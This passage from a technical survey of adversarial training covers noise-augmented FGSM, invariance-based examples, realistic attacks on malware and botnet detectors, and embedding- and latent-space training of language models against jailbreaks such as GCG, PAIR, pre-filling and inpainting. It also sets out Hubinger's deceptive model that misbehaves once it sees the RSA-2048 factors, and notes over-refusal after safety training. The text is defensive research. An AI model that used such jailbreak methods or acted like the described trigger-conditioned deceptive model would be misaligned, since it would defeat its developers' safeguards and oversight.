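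| PGD, 10 steps | 8/255 | 80.7% | 51.3% |

N-FGSM matched GradAlign with a third of the training compute, scoring 44.4% under AutoAttack to GradAlign's 44.1%. At ε = 16/255, the accuracy of random-start training fell to zero, while N-FGSM kept 27.7% under PGD-50-10, compared with 32.2% for ten-step PGD training. The method doesn't always work, as Teymourian and colleagues' results on tissue images showed, and it sometimes needs more noise. For a wider network at 16/255, de Jorge and colleagues raised the noise to 4ε, which lets a colour value move by as much as 80 levels.

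### Why the noise goes unclipped

Earlier methods treated the random start as part of the attack, so the noise and the gradient step together could not exceed ε. De Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as *data augmentation*, which means randomly altering training pictures, for example by cropping them. On this view, the noisy picture is another training picture, and the attack then makes a permitted change of 8/255 to it. That change is measured from the noisy picture, just as an attack on a cropped photograph would be measured from the cropped version.

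Clipping also removes part of the gradient step's effect. Suppose the noise has raised a colour value by 12 levels. If the gradient step adds 8, clipping reduces the total from 20 to 8. Clipping the noise alone would also give 8, so the gradient step has no effect. If the step subtracts 8, the total is 4, and the gradient has moved the clipped value only half the intended distance. The training images therefore become more like images with random noise. In the experiments, clipping lowered robust accuracy at 8/255, and the reduction grew with the amount of noise.

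The next table shows the results de Jorge and colleagues got without clipping when they varied the noise and the step size. All figures are CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD-50-10 at 8/255.

| Noise, up to | Gradient step 6/255 | Gradient step 8/255 | Gradient step 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 44.1% | 47.9% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | 44.4% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| 16/255 | 44.4% | 48.1% | 49.8% |

At the standard step of 8/255, the amount of noise made almost no difference. Longer steps caused catastrophic overfitting unless there was enough noise. Noise of 8/255 was enough for a step of 10/255 but not for 12/255. Larger radii also needed more noise. Noise without a gradient step gave little protection except in very small balls, so the method needs both the noise and the gradient step.

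These results are awkward for Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. The average squared change per colour value in N-FGSM is

$$\frac{(2\varepsilon)^2}{3} + \varepsilon^2 = \frac{7\varepsilon^2}{3}.$$

At ε = 8/255, the square root of this is about 12/255, compared with 8/255 for plain FGSM and 7/255 for random-start FGSM. N-FGSM has the longest perturbations of the three and is the most stable. De Jorge and colleagues found that the loss stayed nearly linear around the training images with N-FGSM, as it does with GradAlign, and suggest that strong noise smooths the loss. If so, either shortening the perturbation or smoothing the loss can keep a single gradient step accurate. They also tried Gaussian noise with the same spread, which has no maximum size, and got 48.3% robust accuracy.

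Training with a larger ε does not replace the noise. When de Jorge and colleagues trained at 12/255 and tested at 8/255, the robust accuracy of random-start FGSM fell from 46.1% to zero. GradAlign's rose from 48.1% to 50.6%, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 81.9% to 73.3%. N-FGSM trained at 12/255 likewise gained two points of robust accuracy and lost nine points on unaltered images. At 16/255, it lost accuracy on both. Raising the noise from 4/255 to 16/255, by contrast, lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only about one point.

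Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020), in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, had already used a milder version, with noise of up to ε, a step of ε and no clipping, so a pixel value could move by up to 2ε. They used it only for training, because the resulting images lie outside the permitted bound and could change what a person sees in them. For testing, they used 50-step PGD and the gradient-free attack SPSA inside the bound, and counted the lower of the two accuracies. They found SPSA necessary because networks trained with single-step attacks often resisted gradient attacks but had no robustness to gradient-free ones.

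### When the change alters the right answer

Adversarial training keeps the original label on the altered input. This is harmless if the input still shows the same thing. But if the change is large enough to move the input into another class, the label is wrong, and training teaches the model to ignore a difference between the two classes.

Suppose a classifier must decide whether a number is positive, and its training data are 0.3, labelled positive, and −1, labelled negative. With a training radius of 0.2, the altered examples reach 0.1 and −0.8, and a boundary at zero classifies them all correctly. With a radius of 0.5, they reach −0.2 and −0.5. Because −0.2 keeps its positive label, the model can fit both only by moving its boundary below −0.2, and it will then misclassify −0.1 as positive. In a robustness test around 0.3 with the same radius, the shifted boundary would pass despite this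 error, while the correct boundary would fail.

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) calls an input an *invariance-based adversarial example* if its true class has changed but the model's prediction has not. In an ordinary adversarial example, the prediction changes and the true class stays the same. Jacobsen found that image classifiers trained to resist ordinary adversarial examples were more vulnerable to invariance-based ones than undefended classifiers were.

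*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports results for a model robust within a given norm bound, tested on images altered within that bound. The model agreed with human labellers on only 60% of the images altered by an automated attack and on 12% of those altered by hand, which is no better than chance. The perturbation set was evidently too large, because it contained images that people assigned to another class. The boundary of a formal threat model therefore doesn't mark where training becomes harmful. An image can change class without leaving the threat model, and a slightly noisy photograph can fall outside it and still keep its class.

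The same work found the extra vulnerability even in models trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of less than 0.1. N-FGSM's largest change is similar in size, at 24/255 or about 0.094, but two thirds of it is random noise, which is unlikely to turn one object into another, whereas the changes in an invariance attack are chosen to alter what the image shows. The danger also depends on the images, since a few strokes can turn one handwritten digit into another but not a photographed cat into a dog. N-FGSM loses little ordinary accuracy as the noise increases, which is consistent with the noise causing little excessive invariance. This evidence is indirect, because a test set of unaltered photographs may contain few of the borderline cases that would reveal the problem.

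One remedy is to train on invariance-based examples too, with their new labels. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of adversarial example when training mixed them, and recommends against training on one kind after the other. Correct labels are hard to get. An algorithm from earlier work often mislabeled the images, so the researchers had people label them instead. That is practical for a small dataset but not for an attack that makes new examples in every batch.

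### Unrealistic examples against realistic attacks

For programs, network traffic and text, the rules for what an attack may change are more complicated than a limit on each number. A record of network traffic might list the number of connections, the total bytes and the bytes per connection. If an attack changes only one of these, the record describes traffic that cannot exist. PGD ignores such relations. Attacks that preserve them are harder to build and usually slower, so defenders would find it convenient to train with PGD anyway.

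In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on unrealistic examples protects models against realistic attacks in three domains. In each domain, they trained one model on unrealistic examples and another on realistic ones, then attacked both with a realistic attack. The realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example as the fastest unrealistic attack in the same domain.

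| Domain | Attack | Realistic? | Seconds per example | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | DeepWordBug | No | 0.15 | 1 |
| Text | PWWS | Yes | 0.57 | 3.8 |
| Text | TextFooler | Yes | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Botnet traffic | PGD | No | 0.12 | 1 |
| Botnet traffic | FENCE | Yes | 0.95 | 7.9 |
| Malware | PGD | No | 0.002 | 1 |
| Malware | MoEvA2 | No | 36 | 18,000 |
| Malware | AIMED | Yes | 45.3 | 22,650 |

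**Text.** DeepWordBug replaces characters in important words, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". TextFooler and PWWS replace whole words, for example "poorly" with "faintly". A proofreading program filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. TextFooler's output consists of words, but it is realistic only in a loose sense, because Morris and colleagues found that it often changed the meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, for one epoch on original text and four on altered text. The table gives accuracy under each realistic attack.

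| Dataset | Trained on | Under TextFooler | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | Original text only | 5.49% | 12.22% |
| | DeepWordBug | 9.34% | 19.57% |
| | TextFooler | 17.72% | 27.51% |
| Tweet Offensive | Original text only | 11.56% | 18.45% |
| | DeepWordBug | 19.20% | 28.01% |
| | TextFooler | 43.21% | 44.95% |
| AG News | Original text only | 16.07% | 32.37% |
| | DeepWordBug | 17.29% | 39.87% |
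| | TextFooler | 26.14% | 45.72% |

The unrealistic examples helped every time, but gave only 12% to 56% of the improvement from TextFooler's examples. The comparison under PWWS is fairer because neither model had trained on that attack. Extending the DeepWordBug training from 5 epochs to 20 did not close the gap.

**Botnet traffic.** The detector's task is to pick out traffic from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The FENCE attack follows the gradient as PGD does, but after changing one feature, it adjusts related features to keep the record consistent. All of FENCE's examples satisfied the constraints that the researchers checked, and none of PGD's did. Training on PGD's examples nevertheless defended against FENCE as well as training on FENCE's own. With either method, accuracy under FENCE rose to 100% for the botnets Neris (from 0%), Rbot (from 85%) and Virut (from 71%). Performance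 on unaltered traffic fell less with PGD training. On Virut, the area under the ROC curve (50% for guessing, 100% for perfect detection) was 80.0% before adversarial training, 78.8% after PGD training and 71.9% after FENCE training.

The perfect scores may overstate the detectors' robustness. FENCE depends on the model's gradients, so masked gradients could make the attack fail even if the detector is still vulnerable. The researchers report no gradient-free attack on these detectors. The Rbot result has little practical value, since that detector scored only 63.5% on ordinary traffic.

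**Malware.** AIMED modifies Windows program files, runs them in an isolated environment to check that they still work, and breeds new variants from the most successful ones. The target was a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Dyrmishi and colleagues used each attack to generate altered versions of 1,500 malicious programs, added them to the training data and retrained the classifier.

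| Retrained on examples from | Examples that satisfy the written constraints | Accuracy under AIMED |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without constraints | 2% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 with constraints | 100% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 95.24% |

Only AIMED's examples helped. At the listed speeds, generating 1,500 of them takes about 19 hours, compared with three seconds for PGD's. Accuracy stayed flat even when the researchers used 6,000 examples from each unrealistic attack, including PGD. MoEvA2 with constraints took about 15 hours, and its examples did not help even though they broke none of the written rules. Those rules describe only some of what makes a file a working program, but the result still shows that obeying more rules does not by itself make an example more useful for training.

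### Direction, distance and coverage

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples help when they resemble realistic ones in direction and distance and change the same features. They measured direction by the cosine similarity between the two attacks' changes to the same input. For distance they introduced *aggressiveness*,

$$\frac{D(x,\hat x)}{D(x,x^{nn})},$$

where $D$ is the Euclidean distance, $\hat x$ is the altered input and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest real example that the model correctly places in the attacker's target class. A value of 1 means that the attack moved the input as far as the nearest such example. The last column below divides the improvement from unrealistic training by the improvement from realistic training.

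| Dataset | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic attack | Aggressiveness, realistic attack | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes, DeepWordBug | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 31% |
| Tweet Offensive, DeepWordBug | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 24% |
| Neris, PGD | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Rbot, PGD | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 100% |
| Virut, PGD | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Malware, PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 3% |

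Direction alone cannot explain these results. The film reviews and Neris have almost the same cosine similarity, but unrealistic training gave less than a third of the possible improvement on the film reviews and all of it on Neris. Distance explains the results even less well. DeepWordBug moved its inputs about as far as TextFooler did, but training on its examples gave only part of the possible improvement. Training on PGD examples gave the full improvement on Neris, even though PGD moved the records only a quarter as far as FENCE did. Direction and distance both differ in the malware result, so it fits either explanation and can't distinguish between them.

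The figures are also hard to compare across domains. For traffic and malware, the researchers measured changes in the input features. For text, they measured changes in the model's last hidden layer, where a two-class model mostly separates one class from the other. Any change that flips the answer has to move the text towards the other class in that layer, so two successful attacks would probably look similar there even if they altered the words in different ways. The published table of malware distances also lists a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 629 for MoEvA2, which is impossible for 1,500 non-negative numbers, and a standard deviation of zero for AIMED. If the 629 belongs to AIMED, a few extreme files may account for most of its mean of 42.26.

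Coverage explains the results better. On the botnet data, PGD changed every feature it could, most of them slightly, while FENCE changed only a few. But both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which encrypted web traffic normally uses. The model apparently had one main weakness, which both attacks exposed. In the malware experiment, AIMED mostly changed features that record which system functions a program imports. MoEvA2 changed only byte frequencies, so training on its examples didn't prepare the forest for changes to the imports. PGD did change the import features, but by tiny amounts. It also needs gradients, which a random forest doesn't have, so its examples came from attacking a separate neural network, whose weaknesses may have been different.

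The evidence on coverage for text is weaker than it looks. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that TextFooler's examples were 72% more spread out than DeepWordBug's for positive film reviews and 6% more for inoffensive tweets. Their score adds up the distances from each successful example to the centre of the group, so an attack with more successes gets a higher score even if its examples are no more varied. An average distance would have been more informative.

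The three domains also differ in their training procedures. The botnet detector trained on new adversarial examples throughout, as in the min-max scheme, whereas the malware classifier retrained on a fixed collection. This difference probably isn't the whole explanation, since the same retraining worked well with AIMED's examples. Coverage remains the most plausible explanation, but it isn't established, because nobody has yet varied it while holding the model, the training procedure and the number of examples fixed.

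### Feasible changes and varied changes

Later work on malware supports both parts of this account. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi et al., 2024) studies a model from a commercial antivirus product that reads reports of what a program did when run in an isolated environment, such as which files it opened. The paper's attack, AutoRobust, uses reinforcement learning to choose changes that a malware author could make without breaking the program, such as opening an extra file or consistently renaming one.

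When the attacker could make up to 1,000 changes, 73.8% of attacks on the original model succeeded. Gradient-based adversarial training reduced this only to 72.2%, while training on feasible changes reduced it to zero. With up to 2,000 changes, the rates were 80.2% for the original model, 71.8% after gradient-based training and 1.6% after training on feasible changes. As in Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware experiment, the gradient attack produced changes that no attacker would make.

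AutoRobust trained on edited reports rather than real programs. Building and running a new program after every change would have taken about seven years of computation, so Tsingenopoulos and colleagues edited the reports directly, which took 45 hours. No program had produced the edited reports, but a suitably modified one could have. They also built a tool that makes such changes to running programs and checked a handful of cases by hand. Because an attacker needs a working program but a defender needs only the features that such a program would have, realistic training can take much less computation than realistic attacks.

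Galovic, Bosansky and Lisy (2021) made a similar comparison in *Improving Robustness of Malware Classifiers using Adversarial Strings*. They perturbed the internal representations of file names and converted the results back into strings. Classifiers trained on the strings were significantly more robust than those trained only on the perturbed representations.

Feasible examples can still be too similar to each other. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) trained seven Android malware detectors against two attacks. Both attacks insert code from harmless apps into malware, choosing from the same collection of pieces, so all of their examples are within the threat model. One attack, APG, picks whichever piece lowers the detector's score most and tends to reuse a few pieces. The other, also called REPLICANT, learns by trial and error, and the researchers kept the examples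 it produced along the way. The table gives average attack success rates after 15 rounds of training.

| Detectors trained on | Attacked by APG | Attacked by REPLICANT |
|---|---|---|
| APG examples | 35.6% | 62.4% |
| REPLICANT examples | 16.3% | 9.9% |

Training on REPLICANT's examples gave better average protection than training on APG's, even against APG itself, though APG's examples worked slightly better for two of the seven detectors. McFadden and colleagues credit the variety of REPLICANT's examples, but REPLICANT may also have supplied more of them. *Phantomware* (2026) offers some evidence that variety matters more than number. In its tests, one attack produced 49 altered samples of a single malware family, but they were too similar to improve detection as much as smaller, more varied sets did for other families.

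McFadden and colleagues also tested the opposite mismatch, in which the threat model includes code missing from the training examples. They trained detectors against REPLICANT using half of the code pieces. The attack succeeded 8.7% of the time when the attacker had the same half, and 91.3% of the time when the attacker had the full collection. The detectors had learned to resist particular pieces of code much more than the general tactic of inserting harmless code. Omitting what the attacker will use can leave a model almost undefended, which is worse than the wasted training that examples outside the threat model can cause.

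### Measuring robustness inside the set

Training on examples outside the perturbation set is valid because the robustness claim is about the finished model, not the examples used to train it. N-FGSM's 48.1% is a valid upper bound on robust accuracy at 8/255 because PGD-50-10 stayed within that radius. The use of 24/255 in training does not strengthen that claim, and a claim of robustness at 24/255 would need its own test.

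An evaluation attack that ignores the rules gives results that are hard to use. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) applied HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, to records with a State field, in which each number stands for a category. Without constraints, the attack produced values as high as 247,739 for that field. A version that enforced the rules produced valid records and took little extra time, so realistic testing need not be as slow as it was for Windows malware. Nassiri (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, ran unconstrained attacks on network-traffic features but treated successes only as weaknesses of the model in its input space, not as proof that an attacker could generate the traffic.

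A test that reuses the training attacker is not enough, even if the attacker keeps to the rules. After each round, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out examples from the agent that had produced the training data. They point out that these examples share the training examples' patterns, so high accuracy does not rule out other weaknesses. They therefore also trained a new agent from scratch against the finished model and reported its success rate. However, the new agent could make only the kinds of change that the old one had used, so the near-zero rates apply only to those changes.

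None of these tests would detect excessive invariance, because they all count an unchanged answer as a success. To detect it, an evaluator has to alter inputs so that their true class changes, then check whether the model's answer changes to match. For images, the evaluator has to ask people what the altered pictures show.

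## Training language models on perturbed embeddings and activations

Developers often train language models on internal vectors that no text would produce, even though people who use the models through a website can send only text. They do this because searching over tokens takes far more computation, and because some failures may need an input that nobody can construct during training. This approach relies on a *relaxation*, which replaces a hard search over real inputs with an easier search over a different, usually larger, space.

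### Describing an input instead of producing it

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed *relaxed adversarial training* for failures of the second kind. Evan Hubinger developed the proposal in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. The goal is a model that never behaves unacceptably. Honest mistakes and useless answers count as acceptable.

Hubinger's hard case is a deceptive model that behaves well until it sees a sign that training is over. The sign could be the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored when Hubinger wrote. The model can check the factors with one multiplication. An adversary can't put them in a training prompt without first factoring the number, but somebody may publish them after the model is deployed.

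Christiano's adversary only has to describe such an input, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The description is called a *pseudo-input*, and Christiano sets two conditions for the method to work:

- The model can learn, without too much extra difficulty, to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input.
- If the model behaves unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary can easily find one.

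The first condition restricts what the adversary may describe. "Inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" can't be a pseudo-input, because the description already assumes the failure, so no amount of training could make the model safe on it.

Hubinger replaces this restriction with probabilities. Treat a pseudo-input α as a condition that a real input x may or may not meet, and let M be the model. Hubinger approximates the chance of unacceptable behaviour in deployment as

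$$\max_{\alpha}\; P\big(\alpha(x)\big)\cdot P\big(M(x)\text{ is unacceptable}\mid \alpha(x)\big),$$

where x is drawn from the inputs the model will meet in use, and penalises the model by an estimate of this quantity. If one input in 1,000 contains the factors and the model misbehaves on 90% of those, the product is 0.09%. A condition that no input will ever meet gets a penalty of zero, however badly the model would behave under it.

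Hubinger wants the estimates to come from an overseer, a more capable version of the model that works with people and with tools for inspecting the original. The estimates are difficult to make because the overseer can't produce the inputs either, yet must judge how the model would behave on them.

Perturbing a network's internal vectors is a cruder way to do the same thing. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) argues that such an attack can activate the circuitry behind a failure without the input that would normally trigger it. If some direction in an inner layer represents "the factors are here", an attack could push the vector that way without knowing the factors. But the attack has no counterpart to P(α(x)), so it treats likely and impossible internal states alike, as long as the perturbation is small enough.

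### Perturbing the embeddings

In *continuous adversarial training* (CAT), Xhonneux and colleagues attack the token embeddings, the model's first internal vectors. The attack adds a change δᵢ with Euclidean norm at most ε to each token's embedding. They set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average embedding norm, depending on the model. The attack then uses ten gradient steps to search for the changes that make a specified harmful reply ŷ most likely.

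With E(x) for the prompt's embeddings, y for a refusal, and $(x_u, y_u)$ for an ordinary request and its answer, training minimises the average of

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta)\;+\;\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u).$$

The first two terms favour the refusal over the harmful reply, and cut-offs keep training from pushing either term too far. Without the third term, the model could do well on the training objective by refusing everything.

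A variant called CAPO does without the ordinary requests and compares the model with its original version $p_0$ instead:

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta)}{p_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)}.$$

Here h measures how much training has increased the refusal's advantage over the harmful reply. The loss is lowest when h equals 1/(2β), so moving further from the original model does not reduce it.

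Xhonneux and colleagues tested the trained models with text attacks on 40 harmful requests. They used GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which generates jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| | CAPO | 20% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
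| | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 42.5% | 0% | 10% |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Training on perturbed embeddings clearly helped against typed attacks. The perturbations were essential, since fine-tuning Gemma with the CAPO loss but without them made it no more robust. But CAT barely helped Mistral against PAIR and did not help Phi-3 against it at all. CAPO did much better, though part of its success on Mistral may be over-refusal. The CAPO-trained Mistral answered only about two thirds of a set of harmless requests such as "Tell me a story", while the original model answered all of them.

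Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that the embedding attack, which needs less compute, could stand in for GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, all versions of Gemma that differ in the training radius. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about models trained in other ways, or about attacks unlike GCG.

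### Perturbing the inner layers

*Latent adversarial training* (LAT) applies the perturbation further inside the network. Casper and colleagues split the network into a first part f, which turns the input into a vector of activations, and a second part g, which turns the activations into an output. The training problem is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

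This attack is untargeted, meaning it looks for any change that raises the loss on the correct output. Casper and colleagues want models that withstand failures their developers did not foresee, including planted backdoors (*trojans*). They do not assume that a real attacker could reach the inner layers.

Their clearest result is for images. They planted eight trojans in an ImageNet classifier, then trained it further on clean images while perturbing either the pixels or the activations of a late layer. They tested both versions on 18 kinds of attack that neither had trained on, and measured the best trade-offs between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. Perturbing the late layer improved these trade-offs 68% more than perturbing the pixels did.

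For a text classifier that recognises descriptions of injuries, activation perturbations had an advantage of only about 1% over embedding perturbations. Training on pixel perturbations made most versions of the image classifier more vulnerable to the other attacks, and some settings of both embedding and activation perturbations made a language model respond more strongly to its planted trigger.

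*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a targeted attack. It pairs each harmful prompt with a refusal $y$ and a harmful reply $\tilde y$. The attack searches for the perturbation that minimises the loss on $\tilde y$, and the model then learns to produce $y$ despite the perturbation.

They perturbed the *residual stream*, the running vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to, at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, and limited the size of the perturbation separately at each layer. They perturbed only the prompt's tokens, because the attack and the model's training have different target replies and share only the prompt. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. In the pre-filling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. AutoPrompt is a gradient-guided search over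 tokens, and the many-shot attack puts many examples of compliance before the request.

| Training | PAIR | Pre-filling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9% | 48.8% | 15.1% | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Compared with refusal training alone, the perturbed training took nine times as many forward and backward passes, and R2D2 took 6,558 times as many for Llama 2. The Llama 3 model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

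The last row adds both embedding and latent attacks, so it doesn't show what the inner layers contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues ran embedding attacks alone on Llama 2, and adding latent attacks gave the best average robustness there. They also warn that in some cases most of the replies their automatic judge counted as successes may have been harmless, so the true success rates could be lower.

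### From altered vectors to typed text

So far the evidence is that training on altered vectors often helps against particular text attacks. Developers would like a stronger conclusion, that a model safe under the relaxed attack is also safe on real inputs. Let T(x) be all the texts an attacker could send in order to get the harmful content that request x asks for, and R(x) the set of altered vectors. If R(x) contains the vectors of every text in T(x), then

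$$\max_{T(x)} L \;\le\; \max_{R(x)} L,$$

and a low worst-case loss on the relaxed set guarantees a low loss on every real attack. To reach the conclusion for a deployed model, the argument needs three premises:

1. The relaxed set covers all real attacks.
2. The search finds the worst points of the relaxed set.
3. Safety on the training requests carries over to new requests.

**Coverage.** CAT's relaxed set does not meet the first premise. Suppose ε is 10% of the size of an embedding. Two embeddings of equal size s lie at a distance of

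$$s\sqrt{2(1-\cos\varphi)},$$

where φ is the angle between them, so one can reach the other only if their cosine similarity is at least 0.995. Few words have a neighbour that close. The ball around a prompt will therefore usually contain no other text at all, let alone a full rephrasing.

A larger radius would include other prompts with the same number of tokens, but never longer prompts, because the attack changes the n vectors it is given and adds none. Every GCG suffix lengthens the prompt, so CAT's success against GCG is generalisation beyond the perturbation set, which the inequality does not explain. A perturbation in an inner layer might affect the reply as extra words would, but nothing guarantees that a perturbation of the permitted size can do so.

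Almost all of the perturbed embeddings correspond to no text, because there are finitely many texts of a given length but infinitely many vectors in the ball. Casper and colleagues note that the mappings between layers deeper in the network are not usually surjective, which means that no input can produce some of the possible internal states.

They see this as an advantage, since the surplus states may stand in for failures that developers have missed. But a model trained to stay safe in states it will never enter may lose useful behaviour. Christiano's first condition addresses the same danger. Casper and colleagues limit it by clipping the perturbed activations to the range of values in the current batch, which rules out extreme values but still allows combinations that no input would produce.

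A weak search for perturbations may be good enough for training, as results from the one-step version of CAPO suggested. But the argument holds only if the worst loss in R(x) is low, and gradient steps can miss the points where the loss is highest.

The training data for these methods consist largely of commands such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". When Xhonneux and colleagues chatted with their own models and with the R2D2 model, the models refused requests in this style but accepted the same requests phrased differently. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story", yet would explain how to build a bomb if the user began with "Could you please". It had apparently learned to react to the form of the sentence as well as its content. A perfect search of the balls around the training commands would not have revealed this.

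### Training on more kinds of prompt

Training on text attacks as well can improve coverage. *MixAT* (2025) combines discrete attacks, which change the text, with continuous attacks, which change the embeddings. It concludes that relying on either kind alone makes it harder for a model to generalise to new attacks.

Another way is to give more weight to the prompts on which the model does worst. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, minimise the worst average loss over all reweightings of the training prompts that stay close to equal weights. In their version, a prompt with loss L gets a weight proportional to

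$$e^{L/(\lambda+\kappa)},$$

where κ is fixed and λ adapts during training. If λ + κ = 2, a prompt with a loss of 3 counts 2.7 times as much as one with a loss of 1. For a CAPO-trained Mistral, this lowered the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 44.1% to 20.6%.

Reweighting cannot help with prompts that are missing from the training data, because the measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite for any distribution that gives weight to such a prompt. If the data contain a request only as a command, the polite version stays at weight zero.

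Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, generate prompts that the training set lacks, because adversarially trained models still fail when someone puts a harmful request in the past tense or translates it into another language. Such prompts are ordinary language and need no optimisation against a particular model. Hu and colleagues attribute the failures to a gap between the average worst-case loss on the training prompts and the same average over all the prompts that could lead to harmful replies. A better search around each training prompt does not narrow this gap.

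Their method, *distributional adversarial training* (DAT), works as follows.

1. Take harmful requests from an existing training set, each with a harmful reply.
2. Give each reply to a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text before a passage as well as after it, and have it write 1,000 prompts that fit the reply.
3. Keep the 16 prompts per request that are best at drawing harmful replies from the model that needs protection, 1,600 in all.
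4. Run CAT on these prompts with no limit on the radius, so that only the number of gradient steps restricts the attack.

A theorem in the paper bounds the remaining gap. If the loss is at most B in absolute value, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by τ on average in total variation (the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event), then the two average losses differ by at most 2Bτ. For example, with a loss of 0 or 1 and τ = 0.1, the true failure rate would be within 20 points of the rate on generated prompts. However, τ compares the generator with the distribution of all real prompts for harmful replies, which nobody can write down.

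The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests from a different benchmark. The inpainting attack uses prompts that a diffusion model wrote to fit a harmful reply. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any attack succeeded, including sending the request directly, which the table leaves out.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
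| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts without perturbations | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Both parts of DAT contribute, since training on generated prompts alone left the model vulnerable to Best-of-N and training on perturbations alone left it vulnerable to inpainting. Hu and colleagues tuned their settings on CAT before transferring them to DAT, so their CAT model, like DAT, apparently had no radius limit. Inpainting still broke it on 88% of requests, which suggests that removing the limit is not enough to achieve coverage.

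DAT's large advantage comes only from the inpainting attack, the same method that produced its training prompts. Against the other attacks, it did about as well as CAT. The comparison includes no past-tense or translated requests, so DAT's effect on the failures that motivated it is still unknown. DAT and CAT both complied with 46% of the prompts in XSTest, a test for needless refusals, while the original model complied with 66%.

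Hu and colleagues have better evidence that the choice of prompts matters. In a separate experiment, increasing the number of generated prompts per request from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate of inpainting from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 most effective prompts out of 1,000, rather than the 16 least effective, raised the share of inpainting attacks the model resisted from 39% to 78%, at equal levels of compliance.

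MixAT's measured robustness depends heavily on the attacks used to test it. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues tested a MixAT-trained Llama-3-8B with direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, and only about 3% of these attacks succeeded. Hu and colleagues' MixAT model resisted GCG almost as well but failed on 77% of requests under inpainting.

### A theory based on in-context learning

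*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers an explanation of why training on the relaxed set helps even if that set doesn't contain the text attacks. It analyzes the same simplified transformer that Fu and colleagues used to study suffix length, and the prompt again contains N solved regression problems and a new one. Fu and Wang add an embedding matrix W, which the model applies to each problem's inputs. The training attack shifts the embedded inputs by up to ε, while the test attack shifts the original inputs of the last M examples by up to ρ.

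They prove that the test error under attack is at most of order

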